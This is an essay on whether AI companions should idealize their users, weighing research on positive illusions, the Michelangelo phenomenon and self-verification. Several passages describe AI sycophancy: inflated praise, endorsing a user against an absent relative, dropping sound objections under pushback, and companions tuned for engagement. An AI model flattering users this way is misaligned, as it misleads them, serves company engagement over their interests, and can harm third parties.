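# When is it good for an AI companion to idealize its user?

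## What idealization, flattery and warmth mean in a companion

An AI companion is an AI system with which a person has an ongoing friendship, romance or similar bond. Nearly all current companions run on language models, the kind of program that powers ChatGPT, and many praise their users often. Is it good for a user if her companion tells her, at the end of an ordinary conversation about her day, that she is brilliant and kind?

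Psychologists have studied a similar question in couples for about thirty years. People in love tend to see their partners more favourably than the partners see themselves, and researchers disagree about when this benefits the admired partner. Unlike a spouse, an AI companion can express admiration endlessly, and a company chose, more or less deliberately, how admiring it would be. Designers therefore have to decide which kinds of warmth and praise to build in.

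### Who has an AI companion

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count as a companion any AI system that provides companionship for a human, "regardless of its designer's intention". This broad definition sensibly includes ChatGPT when a woman talks to it every night about her marriage, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, and excludes a dedicated companion app that a man opens once out of curiosity. Knox and colleagues take no position on whether the system gets anything from the bond; it only has to seem to the person that it does.

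Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on how the pollster asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that in February 2026, 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the shares were 7% and 20% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users".

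Most of that gap comes from different definitions. The center, which is part of Elon University, counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing oneself. In the survey's full tables, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 66% of this group had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Because the group made up 27% of adult internet users, a little over 5% of adult internet users turn to AI when lonely, and between 2% and 3% use it for romantic chat. These figures are close to Pew's 4%.

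Younger people report more companion use. Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too. Companion users reported more loneliness than other respondents, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to use AI this way. The 33% figure probably does not apply to the United States, where young people showed less interest in AI than those in most of the other countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025, 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

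Dedicated companion apps account for little of the companion use in the United States. In Rainie and Husser's tables, 54% of companion users relied mostly on ChatGPT, 27% on Google's Gemini and 1% on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. The apps' share may be larger when measured in hours. Character.AI's chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day across 20 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*.

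Many of these users notice that their AI treats them favourably. In the Elon survey, 31% considered their AI a friend, and 55% agreed that it validates their feelings. Explaining the friendship, one respondent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that AI is better than a real person because it "uses words that uplift me". But 35% said their bot sometimes agrees with them too much.

### Two directions of idealization

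Partner idealization means seeing a partner more favourably than the partner's self-description warrants. This benchmark comes from *The Benefits of Positive Illusions* (Murray, Holmes and Griffin, 1996), which compared people's ratings of their partners with the partners' ratings of themselves. In the paper's running example of a couple, Hillary idealizes Bill if she rates him higher than he rates himself.

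Murray and colleagues acknowledge that Bill's opinion of himself is not the truth about him, but they argue that it is a conservative yardstick because most people already think somewhat too well of themselves. They draw on Taylor and Brown's *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), which gathered the evidence for three common illusions about the self: overly positive self-evaluations, an exaggerated sense of control, and unrealistic optimism. These are called positive illusions, a term for any belief about oneself, a partner or a relationship that is rosier than the evidence supports.

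A companion can idealize its user without creating an illusion, or feed an illusion without idealizing her, and both will often happen. If a user thinks she is slow and selfish but is in fact brilliant and kind, a companion that calls her brilliant and kind idealizes her, because it rates her higher than she rates herself, but it is also right. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that people may simply know their partners better than the partners know themselves, in which case "illusion" is the wrong word. But they found that people's views of their partners owed more to their own self-images and ideals than to anything the partners reported about themselves, which one would not expect of an impartial judge. If a user is already sure of her own genius, a companion that agrees does not idealize her, since it rates her no higher than she rates herself, but it may still be feeding an illusion.

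Murray and colleagues then proposed two hypotheses about Hillary's idealization of Bill. The projected illusions hypothesis is that it makes Hillary happier in the relationship, and the reflected illusions hypothesis is that it makes Bill happier. A projected illusion is the idealization a person directs at a partner, and a reflected illusion is the idealization a person receives.

Both projected and reflected illusions occur with AI. One respondent in the Elon survey described AI as "what people would be if they were more happy and adjusted", which is a clear projected illusion. But a user whose companion calls her brilliant and kind is in Bill's position, as the one being admired. The most directly relevant evidence for her is about reflected illusions, or what happens to people whose partners admire them. The finding that people are happier when they admire their partners does not settle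 her case, although both kinds of finding are often grouped as "positive illusions".

The user may also not enjoy being idealized. Self-verification is the wish to be seen as one sees oneself, even when that view is negative. Someone who strongly wants this may take "you're brilliant" as a sign that the speaker hasn't been paying attention.

### Five kinds of favourable treatment

Accepting a user despite their faults is different from rating them as though they had fewer faults, and a designer can build a companion that does one without the other. Murray and colleagues combine the two when they describe a partner's idealization as a form of unconditional positive regard, the sense of being valued and accepted in spite of one's faults.

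It therefore helps to divide favourable treatment more finely, into the five kinds below. This is a working division for discussing companions, not an established psychological scale, and real remarks often mix the kinds. The examples involve a user who has quarrelled with her sister this week and has also finished a competent but unremarkable short story.

1. Steady liking. "I like talking with you, and a bad week doesn't change that."
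2. Charitable interpretation of faults. "I think you snapped at her because you were scared about the test results." Hillary does the same when she reads Bill's stubbornness in an argument as integrity.
3. Confidence in what the person could become. "Your dialogue is stiff at the moment. I think you could be very good at it in a year."
4. Inflated ratings. "This is one of the finest stories I've ever read."
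5. Endorsement of beliefs or actions. "You're right to cut her off. She has never respected you."

Steady liking, the charitable reading and confidence in her potential differ in what would make each of them false. Steady liking involves almost no claim about the user, so almost nothing about her could refute it. (Whether a companion can like anybody is a separate question.) The charitable reading is a claim about her motive. It may well be correct, but it becomes harder to believe if she snaps at everyone every week, whatever the test results. Confidence in her potential is a forecast that nobody can check for a year, but in offering it the companion also acknowledges that the dialogue is stiff now, and she can use that criticism.

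The inflated rating is false because the story is not that good. Endorsement differs from the others because it is mostly about other people. If the companion misjudges the sister, the mistake harms her as well as the user, and she is not in the conversation to object.

General regard is a favourable view of a person as a whole, rather than of one trait, act or piece of work. Specific accuracy is correct judgment of those particulars. A companion can combine the two, for example by being openly fond of a user while telling her that her story drags in the middle.

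"You're brilliant and kind" is hard to classify as idealization, flattery or warmth because its meaning depends on context, so the opening question has no quick answer. If a companion says it at the end of an evening's chat, it is close to steady liking, and the user will probably hear it that way. But if she has just asked "should I quit my job and write full time?", the same words are a rating, and she may act on it.

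### Where sycophancy, flattery and amiability fit

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. It usually takes the form of inflated ratings and endorsement. Charitable interpretation becomes sycophancy when the evidence no longer supports it, as does confidence in a talent the user has shown no sign of having.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy more broadly, as an AI system excessively or uncritically validating, amplifying or aligning with what a user asserts, whether about a fact, an evaluation or a feeling. Feelings are the hard case for a companion. Telling a user "Of course you're hurt" is harmless if she is hurt, and a friend would say it. Under the narrower definition, the trouble starts when the companion treats her hurt as proof of who was in the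 wrong.

Du and colleagues also point out that a sycophantic answer can be accurate. Sycophancy is a tendency that shows across many answers, not in any single one. If the user's story had been excellent, a companion that calls every story excellent would have been right about hers. To detect the tendency, one has to know what the companion would have told her about a bad story. Another symptom is that language models sometimes raise a sound objection and then drop it when the user pushes back without offering a new argument.

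Flattery normally implies a motive. In the research on human conversation that Du and colleagues review, it is overt, excessive and often strategic praise that gratifies someone's vanity in order to get something. It need not involve a lie, since a flatterer can exaggerate a real merit and leave out the faults. Among the five kinds, it belongs with inflated ratings. The motive does not carry over well to a companion, because a language model is not seeking personal advancement. If anyone gains from the flattery, it is the company that runs the companion, and the company may not have planned it.

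An AI companion also differs from a human flatterer in that it usually praises the user in private. People often flatter in company, where a bystander can show that they find the praise ridiculous.

Unconditional amiability means always liking the user. It doesn't require the companion to agree with her about anything, though it sounds like the most sycophantic trait a companion could have. A companion can say "I won't help you write that message to your sister, and I'm glad you told me about it" or "no, the ending doesn't work" and still be amiable. It can correct or refuse her often, as long as its liking never depends on her being right.

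### How a companion gets its manner

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, including pep talks and love letters. Developers then train it on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them or compliment them, the language model will come to favour such answers too, without anyone intending it. The companion's persona is a description in ordinary prose that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user often never sees. It might give the companion a name, a past and a sense of humour, and instruct it to be affectionate. Users can add to the persona. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their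 bot how to treat them, and 16% had customized its personality. Many systems also save notes on what the user has said and feed the relevant ones back to the model in later conversations. "You're kind" can then become "you're kind, you drove your neighbour to the hospital at two in the morning", which makes the praise more convincing and perhaps better founded.

The persona also matters because it can lead a companion to flatter the user unprompted. Du and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as mostly reactive, meaning that the model goes along with an opinion or feeling the user has stated. Unprompted praise such as "you're brilliant and kind" is more likely to come from a written instruction to be adoring than from training on user ratings alone. A company can delete that instruction in a minute, but removing a tendency that training has spread through the whole model is much harder.

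Commercial incentives can also encourage flattery, since praise is an easy way to keep people talking. Knox and colleagues list these incentives among the causes of harmful traits in companions, along with training towards the wrong target, such as engagement (how much and how often people use the product). Their example is XiaoIce, a Chinese social chatbot whose developers explicitly optimized it for engagement. Some users seem to notice something like this, since 27% in the Elon survey said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking.

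Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what a person wants now and serving what she wants on reflection, which matters when a company replies that it only gives people what they ask for. For example, someone who is trying to quit smoking may still want a cigarette, and handing him one serves only what he wants now. The user with the short story may be in the same position, since she wants to hear tonight that it is finished but also wants to become a better writer.

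## The case that being idealized is good for people

Murray and colleagues think that a good relationship needs some exaggeration. In their view, people are happier with a partner who sees more good in them than they see in themselves, and they may eventually start to see it too. If the same is true of AI companions, a user could benefit from hearing that she is brilliant and kind, even when she doesn't believe it.

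Many psychologists regarded idealization as an unhealthy feature of early infatuation, and expected people who loved an idealized image to be disappointed once living together exposed their partner's faults. In *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (2018), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti contrasts this disappointment model with the self-fulfilment model of Murray and colleagues, in which idealization helps create the relationship, and even the partner, that the idealizer imagines.

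### Measuring an illusion

To test their view, Murray and colleagues had to separate what is there in Bill from what Hillary adds. They started from a simple sum:

perception of partner = partner's reality + perceiver's construction

Nobody can directly measure what Bill is really like, so the researchers used his rating of himself instead. Participants rated themselves, their partner, their ideal partner and the typical partner on 21 traits, such as patient, witty and moody, from 1 (not at all characteristic) to 9 (completely characteristic). The researchers reversed the scores for faults so that a higher number was always more favourable.

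Suppose that Bill rates himself 5 for patient, 7 for kind, 6 for witty and 5 for moody. The moody rating is reversed, which leaves his 5 unchanged, so his average is 5.75. Hillary gives him 6, 8, 6 and 3. Her 3 for moody becomes a 7, so her average is 6.75. In the model, 5.75 of that counts as reality and 1.00 as Hillary's construction, half of which comes from her rating him as less moody than he rates himself.

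Subtraction works for one couple but misleads across many. The difference score contains Hillary's rating of Bill, so any link between that rating and satisfaction will show up in the difference as well. One could replace every self-rating with random numbers, Murray and colleagues point out, and still find a large correlation. They therefore estimated all the likely influences at once. For Bill, the equation is roughly this:

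Bill's satisfaction = a × his view of himself + b × Hillary's view of herself + c × his picture of an ideal partner + d × his view of Hillary + e × Hillary's view of him + error

The coefficient d measures projected illusions and e measures reflected ones. Estimating e means, in effect, comparing men who match in how they see themselves and how they see their partners, but whose partners differ in how highly they think of them.

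Bill's self-rating may not be an accurate measure of what he is like. He may just be modest, in which case the study would show that modest people make good partners. Murray and colleagues reply that participants rated themselves well above the typical partner, which modest people would be unlikely to do, and that people were generally happier with partners who thought well of themselves. Hillary may also see a different side of Bill, since he judges his warmth partly by how he treats his coworkers and she judges it by how he treats her. But the illusions looked just as strong for traits like intelligence, which shouldn't vary much between work and home.

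It is harder to rule out that Hillary is right about Bill and has no illusion. So at most, these data support a claim about people whose partners think better of them than they think of themselves. They don't show whether people benefit from a partner who thinks better of them than they deserve, and a companion that praises everyone alike will often give its user more praise than they deserve.

### How much admiration adds

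The first study drew on two groups of volunteers in Ontario. The "married" group had 82 couples, most of them visitors to a science museum in Toronto. Sixty of these couples were married and the rest were engaged or living together, and they had been together for an average of six and a half years. The other group had 98 dating couples, who were 19 years old on average and had been together for an average of 19 months. Everyone answered without consulting their partner, and also rated three statements about the relationship, such as "I am extremely happy with my relationship."

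The path coefficient from idealizing one's partner to one's own satisfaction was .339 in the married group and .526 in the dating group. The coefficient from being idealized to one's own satisfaction was .203 and .242, respectively. All four were statistically significant. In the married group, people whose partners rated them one standard deviation higher, or about 0.9 points on the 9-point scale, tended to be about a fifth of a standard deviation more satisfied. This is a little under a quarter of a point on a scale where the average was already about 8.

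Being idealized by a partner went with roughly half the gain in satisfaction that idealizing the partner did. People in happy couples usually get both benefits, because they idealize their partners too. A user who sees her AI companion as just a handy program can get only the smaller benefit. If she idealizes the companion, she may get the larger one too, but it would come from her own view of the companion, so the companion would not have to flatter her.

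The gap between the coefficients probably overstates the difference between the effects, though. The larger coefficient links two sets of answers from the same person, so a habit of choosing high numbers would raise both. The smaller one, for the effect of being admired, links Hillary's answers to Bill's, so such a habit is less likely to explain it. Murray and colleagues tried to remove this bias by controlling for self-esteem and for ratings of the typical partner, and both links remained.

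The benefit of being idealized did not appear in every analysis. With simple difference scores, a method Murray and colleagues distrust, the correlation between being idealized and being satisfied was .22 for married men, .18 for married women and .16 for dating men. None of these reached the usual standard of significance, and dating women showed no reliable correlation. When the researchers looked trait by trait, they found a benefit for dating men and married women but not for dating women or married men.

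Murray and colleagues split their participants by self-esteem and found that people with low self-esteem, like those with high self-esteem, tended to be happier when their partners thought well of them. Research on self-verification suggests the opposite for some married people, but Murray's result is especially encouraging for anyone who wants to build an admiring companion.

Murray and colleagues also had 56 of the dating couples rate each other on more concrete qualities, such as musical and athletic ability, and idealization still went with greater satisfaction for both partners. They had wondered whether illusions help only with vague traits. Hillary, for example, might enjoy hearing that she is warm, but praise for her athletic skill would do little for her if accidents in school gym classes had convinced her that she was clumsy. The finding mildly supports inflated ratings even for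 concrete traits, at least as far as satisfaction goes.

But the admiration in these couples was mild. Married people rated their partners 6.51 on average, about a quarter of a point above the partners' average self-rating of 6.24. Dating women rated their boyfriends 0.84 points higher than the boyfriends rated themselves, and dating men did not idealize their girlfriends on average, mainly because the women already rated themselves highly. A companion that calls every user brilliant and kind is in effect giving every user a 9. A rating of 9 is nearly three standard deviations above the average rating married participants gave, so few people in the study, if any, can have had a partner who admired them that much. With admiration that strong, satisfaction might keep rising, level off, or fall.

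The pattern doesn't seem to be peculiar to young heterosexual couples in Ontario. *A Test of Positive Illusions Versus Shared Reality Models of Relationship Satisfaction* (Conley and colleagues, 2009) looked for it in the American Couples Study, a survey from 1978 and 1979. In that survey, 784 lesbian, 969 gay male, 645 heterosexual cohabiting and 4,287 married couples rated themselves, their partners and their ideal partners on 16 traits. In all four groups, people who saw their partners more favourably than the partners saw themselves tended to be more satisfied with their relationships. Conley and colleagues found no sign that gay men and lesbians benefited more than others from an admiring partner, though they had thought this might happen because so many people thought badly of gay men and lesbians.

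They also tested a rival theory, that couples are happier when they agree about what each of them is like. This "shared reality" model fitted badly in every group, scoring between .80 and .83 on a common index of fit where they wanted more than .90. But the partners' ratings agreed too little for the researchers to extract a measure of agreement and correlate it with satisfaction, so the poor fit is not evidence against the idea that people want their partners to know them.

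Conley and colleagues suggest that both theories could be right if people like their partners to see them too favourably, as long as nobody points out that the view is inaccurate. In both studies, partners reported their admiration privately on a questionnaire, whereas an AI companion tells the user directly, which invites her to compare the praise with what she knows about herself.

The survey greatly widens the range of couples studied, although over 90% of the participants were white and the gay and lesbian volunteers were probably more open about their sexuality than most. It adds less to the case that being admired is good for people, because Conley and colleagues mainly discuss the admirer's satisfaction.

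### Whether the admiration comes first

These findings are all correlations from a single point in time, and Murray and colleagues stress that such data cannot show what causes what. Being happy may lead people to idealize their partners. Reflected illusions have the same problem, because Bill is presumably easier to live with when he is content, and Hillary may rate him highly for that reason.

*The Self-Fulfilling Nature of Positive Illusions in Romantic Relationships* (1996), by the same three psychologists, measured idealization and well-being in both members of dating couples three times in a year. The relationships in which partners idealized each other most were the most likely to last, even when the couple had conflicts and doubts. People who idealized their partners more at the start also reported larger gains in satisfaction over the year, and larger drops in conflict and doubt.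 These results are hard to reconcile with the disappointment model, at least over a year. Bortolotti notes that some research on long-married couples supports that model, because it found that spouses who saw each other more realistically were more satisfied.

Murray and Holmes (1997), in *A Leap of Faith?*, tested more directly whether idealization or satisfaction comes first. They measured a broader set of illusions, including exaggerated beliefs about one's control over the relationship and unrealistic optimism about its future. Among dating couples, strong illusions predicted later increases in satisfaction, but satisfaction did not predict later increases in illusions. If idealization were only a by-product of happiness, one would expect the reverse.

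Murray later led *Tempting Fate or Inviting Happiness?* (2011), a study of 222 newlyweds, according to Big Think's *In Love, Better to Be Blind*. Satisfaction fell markedly overall in the three years after the wedding, but the people who had most unrealistically idealized their partners when they married showed no decline. This held when the researchers controlled for how positively people saw their partners in general and, in a separate analysis, for the possibility that well-adjusted people end up in better marriages.

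Supporters of positive illusions often cite this result, but it concerns the happiness of the person doing the idealizing. If Hillary saw Bill as her ideal man on their wedding day, the result predicts that she will still be happy three years later, but it doesn't establish that he will be. An AI companion has no wedding-day hopes to protect, so the finding is mostly irrelevant to whether being idealized is good for the user.

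None of these studies was an experiment, so even with controls they can't fully rule out that being well suited leads couples both to idealize each other and to stay happy. Still, the order of events fits the claim that admiration contributes to satisfaction, and the evidence is fairly strong for the admirer's own satisfaction.

### Growing into a partner's opinion

The most important result for the person being idealized is that, in the year-long study of dating couples, people came to share their partners' idealized images of them. If Hillary thought Bill was more patient than he thought he was, Bill's opinion of his own patience tended to move towards hers.

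Bortolotti describes three ways Murray and colleagues think idealization becomes self-fulfilling. One is buffering, in which Hillary's high opinion of her partner, Bill, makes her feel secure, so that a quarrel does less damage. Another is transformation, in which she reinterprets his weaknesses as strengths and deals with problems without pulling away from him. Both happen in Hillary's mind, and Bill benefits only indirectly, because she is calmer and more generous. In the third, which psychologists call reflected appraisal, Bill learns what he is like partly from how Hillary treats him, and he begins to see himself as she does.

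A user has little to gain from buffering or transformation, because her AI companion is unlikely to leave after a quarrel anyway. If its admiration does her lasting good, it will probably be through reflected appraisals. This mechanism could apply here because it changes how the admired person sees herself and doesn't require her to admire anyone back. Whether an AI's opinion can influence her that much is a separate question.

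How much good idealization does depends on what changed in these couples. Bortolotti takes the results to mean that partners rose to the challenge and displayed the qualities first attributed to them. This may have happened, since someone whose partner treats him as patient has a reputation to live up to and may get some practice at patience. But the study used self-ratings as its stand-in for reality, and people can rate themselves more highly without behaving any differently. In a passage Bortolotti quotes, Murray and colleagues write of turning "self-perceived frogs" into princes, and "self-perceived" refers to how people saw themselves rather than how they behaved.

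A companion's praise can raise a user's self-rating without changing the trait she is rating. This hardly matters if she is kind but thinks herself selfish, because she would be better off believing her companion even if that never led her to act more kindly. It is a serious problem for a skill such as writing fiction. If the companion keeps telling her that her stories are superb and she comes to agree, her self-rating will rise as much as if her writing had improved.

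### The Michelangelo phenomenon

In *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (1999), Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues proposed that people move towards the person they want to be when a close partner sees them and treats them as that person. They called this the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's description of carving as releasing a figure already in the stone. In four studies using different groups and methods, people who felt more of this support from a partner also reported moving closer to their ideal selves.

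*The Michelangelo Phenomenon* (Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro, 2009) uses a couple named John and Mary to explain how one partner can help the other become more like the person she wants to be. Mary would like to be more sociable. John affirms her in perception when he believes she can be, and interprets the evenings when she isn't charitably. He affirms her in behaviour when he steers the conversation at a dinner party so that she tells one of her best stories. With his help, she is sociable that evening, and if this happens often enough, she becomes a more sociable person.

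Some of the evidence does not rely on people's ratings of their own partners. One study recruited pairs of friends. One friend rated how affirming their dating partner was and how well their own goals were going, and the other friend rated the same two things. When the second friend described the partner as affirming, the first was more likely to report progress towards their ideal self. In another study, unpublished when Rusbult and colleagues described it, researchers filmed married couples discussing a goal that each spouse had. Trained coders scored how far the partner helped to clarify plans, offered assistance and refrained from criticizing the pursuit of the goal. Four months later, people with more affirming partners were more likely to say they had achieved the goal. This study is also correlational, and partners of people who were already succeeding may have found it easier to be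 encouraging. But it comes closer than the Murray studies to showing a change in someone's life.

A partner's affirmation helps most when it supports the person's own ideals. Rusbult and colleagues had people rate 25 attributes on how desirable each was for someone of their age and sex, how far it belonged to their own ideal self, and how far their partner's thoughts and actions promoted it. People moved closer to their ideals and were happier in their relationships when their partners promoted those ideals. Once the researchers accounted for this, promoting generally desirable qualities made no significant difference. If Mary wants to get fit, she may enjoy John's praise of her taste in clothes, but she gains far more when he backs her exercise plan.

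Rusbult and colleagues use the term "Pygmalion phenomenon" for cases where John pushes Mary towards his own ideal, whatever hers may be. They report that it goes with lower well-being for both Mary and the couple. This seems to conflict with the work of Murray and colleagues, who found that people's flattering views of their partners came largely from their own ideals, and that the partners were happier for being seen that way. The most likely explanation is that the traits on Murray's list were mostly ones that nearly everybody would like to have, such as kindness and patience. On those traits, John's ideal for Mary would usually match her ideal for herself, so the study could not show what happens when the two conflict.

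A companion's ideal for its user could easily conflict with the user's own. If a user drafting a short story wants to write well, a companion that shares this aim can help her plan the next draft and hold her to it. Confidence in what she could become suits this aim, as long as the companion also criticizes her present draft honestly. But if the company has trained the companion mainly to keep her talking, it may encourage her to become the company's ideal customer, who comes back every evening to be told that her story needs no more work.

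Rusbult and colleagues argue that people can only help a partner well if they understand what the partner is like now, including the partner's flaws and self-image. An AI companion that tells its user they are already everything they hope to be lacks that understanding.

### Satisfaction and the person's wider good

The couples research mostly measures satisfaction with the relationship, and people can be satisfied with a relationship that is bad for them. The problem is worse for AI companions, because the company also wants users to be satisfied. Evidence that admiration keeps users happy with their companions would not show that the users were better off.

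The Michelangelo research partly answers this objection. In *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being* (2002), Drigotas studied people in dating relationships and found that those whose partners affirmed their ideal selves had greater personal well-being, even after he controlled for relationship satisfaction. He measured well-being only once, so happier people may have attracted or noticed more support. His finding also applies only to partners who support a person's own aims, which is narrower than thinking highly of that person.

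Flattering beliefs in general have mixed effects. Bortolotti cites research in which people with unrealistically high opinions of themselves coped better after the death of a spouse, as judged partly by their family and friends. She also cites a study of students who overestimated their academic ability. At first these students felt better than their classmates did, but over time they became less engaged with their studies and their self-esteem fell. Their results were no better than those of more realistic students, and when they didn't get the grades they expected, they decided grades mattered less.

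Bortolotti concludes that an optimistic belief's accuracy matters less than whether it keeps a person working towards her goals through setbacks. By that test, a user may benefit from believing she could become a fine writer, even if the odds are against it, because the belief gives her a reason to revise her story. She would have no reason to revise it if she believed it was already superb.

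## The case that people need to be known more than admired

Murray's couples seem to have come to share their partners' good opinions of them. But William Swann, a social psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has argued since 1983 that people often resist such opinions. According to his self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, so someone who thinks she is slow and selfish will be uneasy with a partner who finds her brilliant and kind. If Swann is right, an adoring AI companion may unsettle users who think badly of themselves, the ones its designers most want to comfort.

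### Why people defend a low opinion of themselves

Children learn what they are like from how other people treat them. Ashokkumar and Swann explain in *The Saboteur Within* that children whom adults treat badly often decide they are worth little. Swann argues that people hold on to such opinions because they use their self-views to decide what to do and to predict what will happen to them. A woman who believes she is bad with money lets her husband handle the mortgage, and isn't surprised when she overdraws her account. If every compliment changed her mind, she would have little idea what to attempt or expect. Couples also get along more easily when they agree about what each of them is like. If Bill knows that Hillary is a nervous cook, he won't invite twelve people to dinner.

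Ashokkumar and Swann's extreme example is William Thompson, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Thompson's memory loss was so severe that he forgot who he was, did not know how to act towards people and could not keep up relationships. His case suggests that people need a stable self-view, but not that they need to keep a bad one. Someone could replace a low opinion of herself with a better one over several years without ever being as unsure of who she was as Thompson.

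Swann and his colleagues tested the theory by asking people to think aloud while choosing whether to meet someone who had evaluated them favourably or someone who had evaluated them unfavourably. Those with negative self-views were drawn to the favourable evaluation at first, then grew wary of it and tended to pick the critic. One said the critic "seems to know more about me". But when researchers hurried people, or had them rehearse a phone number while choosing, even those with negative self-views picked the admirer. Ashokkumar and Swann conclude that praise pleases people immediately, but noticing that it doesn't fit their self-view takes time and attention.

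A companion's praise may likewise please a user at bedtime and bother her the next day. A company that trains its model on quick ratings of single answers would record only the pleasure.

In another experiment that Ashokkumar and Swann describe, people with negative self-views showed signs of feeling threatened in their blood pressure, faces and posture when they received positive feedback. They were energized when the feedback was negative.

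### Courtship and marriage

In a 1994 survey of 176 married and dating couples, Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon asked people to rate themselves and their partners on qualities such as intelligence, and to report how close they felt. Dating people felt closest to partners who rated them favourably, even if they thought little of themselves. Married people felt closest to spouses who saw them as they saw themselves. Even married people who thought well of themselves felt less close to spouses who rated them extremely favourably.

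Ashokkumar and Swann think that people who are dating mainly want to keep the relationship alive, and start to want understanding once they feel sure of their partner. A survey can't establish this. A husband who has stopped paying attention may misjudge his wife and also make her feel distant. The neglect would then cause the distance, and the misjudgment would only be a sign of the neglect. Later studies found that people were especially likely to divorce partners who did not share their negative self-views. Divorce is a more serious outcome than a questionnaire answer, but neglect could explain that result too.

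### Comparing the two motives

Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, pooled studies that could be used to compare self-verification with self-enhancement, the wish for favourable evaluations. They needed studies that had measured participants' self-views, because both theories predict that people with a high opinion of themselves will like praise. Roughly 70% of people in an ordinary sample have a high opinion of themselves, so without that measure it's impossible to distinguish between the theories.

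The test comes down to roughly this equation:

reaction to feedback = e × favourability + v × (favourability × self-view) + error

The coefficient e measures self-enhancement and v measures self-verification. Suppose favourability is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and self-view is +1 for a high opinion of oneself and −1 for a low one. Someone with a high opinion of herself then prefers praise to criticism by 2(e + v), and someone with a low opinion of herself prefers it by 2(e − v). The person with the low opinion prefers criticism only if v is larger than e. If v is positive but smaller than e, she still prefers praise, but less strongly than the person with the high opinion does.

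Kwang and Swann report both effects as correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

| Type of response | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about feedback | .29 | .13 |
| Judgments, such as how accurate the feedback is | .18 | .30 |
| Seeking feedback | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | .05 | .19 |

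A person who thinks badly of herself will usually feel better after praise, but she may well find criticism just as believable. The feedback she seeks depends on how researchers ask. When people rated how much they would like to read each evaluation, the preference for favorable feedback (self-enhancement) was stronger than the preference for feedback that matched their view of themselves (self-verification), at .41 against .27. The order reversed when they had to choose which evaluation to see, with self-verification at .32 and self-enhancement at .18.

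Kwang and Swann's calculation in effect treats each of thousands of participants as a separate study, which makes small differences look certain, so they present every difference in the table as highly significant. If we count studies instead, the differences for feelings and for both kinds of relationship are still significant, but those for judgments and for seeking feedback could easily be due to chance.

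### The risk of rejection

Kwang and Swann explain the last two rows by pointing out that people can be known only by a partner who stays. If a new boyfriend agrees that a woman is dull, he may be about to leave her, but a husband of ten years can agree that she is hopeless at tennis without worrying her. In one experiment with 50 people, those with negative self-views strongly preferred an admirer to a critic once they thought the critic was likely to reject them.

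The idea is plausible, but the figures depend on how Kwang and Swann sorted the studies. They classed all dating relationships as high-risk. They classed marriages as low-risk unless the researchers had asked about someone's overall worth or about qualities central to the relationship, such as warmth. They reasoned that a husband who agrees that his wife is cold is also calling her a poor wife. This rule put the married couples from two of Murray's papers in the high-risk group. Moving those couples to the low-risk group makes self-enhancement and self-verification equal in that group, at about .14 each.

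An AI companion never rejects anyone, so on Kwang and Swann's account its user resembles a secure wife more than a new girlfriend, and she should want it to see her accurately from the first week. But they also suggest that people avoid excessive admirers partly because an admirer may end up disappointed and leave, which a companion won't do. Excessive praise would still seem to come from someone who doesn't know her, so the theory predicts that she will mind it, though perhaps less than she would from a husband.

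This assumes that she feels safe. In *Parasocial relationships and self discrepancies*, Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin (2008) note that people with low self-esteem exaggerate the threat of rejection and so keep their distance from partners. Such a user might hear rejection in a companion's blunt comment on her story. Derrick and colleagues argue that one-sided bonds, such as a fan's attachment to a celebrity, benefit people with low self-esteem. But earlier research had not found such people more likely than others to form these bonds, so a lack of rejection may not be enough to attract them to an AI companion.

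### Murray's reply

Murray and colleagues tested for self-verification in the couples they studied by multiplying each person's self-rating by their partner's rating of them, much as in the equation above. If people want partners to share their self-views, they should be happier when the two ratings agree, even on something unflattering. Among married couples, agreement made no difference to the satisfaction of the person being rated. People, including those with low self-esteem, were happier with spouses who thought well of them.

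Dating women at first looked like an exception, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed one woman whose satisfaction was six standard deviations below average. Even with her included, the least happy women were those who had relatively low opinions of themselves and whose boyfriends shared those opinions, which is the opposite of what Swann would predict.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether partners ranked a person's traits in the same order. Hillary and Bill might agree, for example, that he is wittier than he is patient, even if she rates him higher on both traits than he rates himself. This is a fairer test of being known, because a partner can score well on it without thinking badly of anyone. It did not predict satisfaction either, and all eight correlations were between -.12 and .12.

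They suggested that self-verification might matter more for the public, easily checked attributes that Swann had studied, such as athletic ability. But they found no sign of self-verification in their married couples, even for the most public traits on their list, such as intelligence and wit.

Their data are weaker evidence about people who think badly of themselves. Married men rated themselves an average of 6.18 out of 9 (standard deviation 0.68), and the women's figures were similar. If the ratings followed a bell curve, only about one person in twenty scored below the midpoint of 5. So the study shows that people with a middling opinion of themselves like a partner to think better of them. But it probably included few people who would call themselves slow and selfish, and Swann's most striking claim is about those people.

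### Feeling over-idealized

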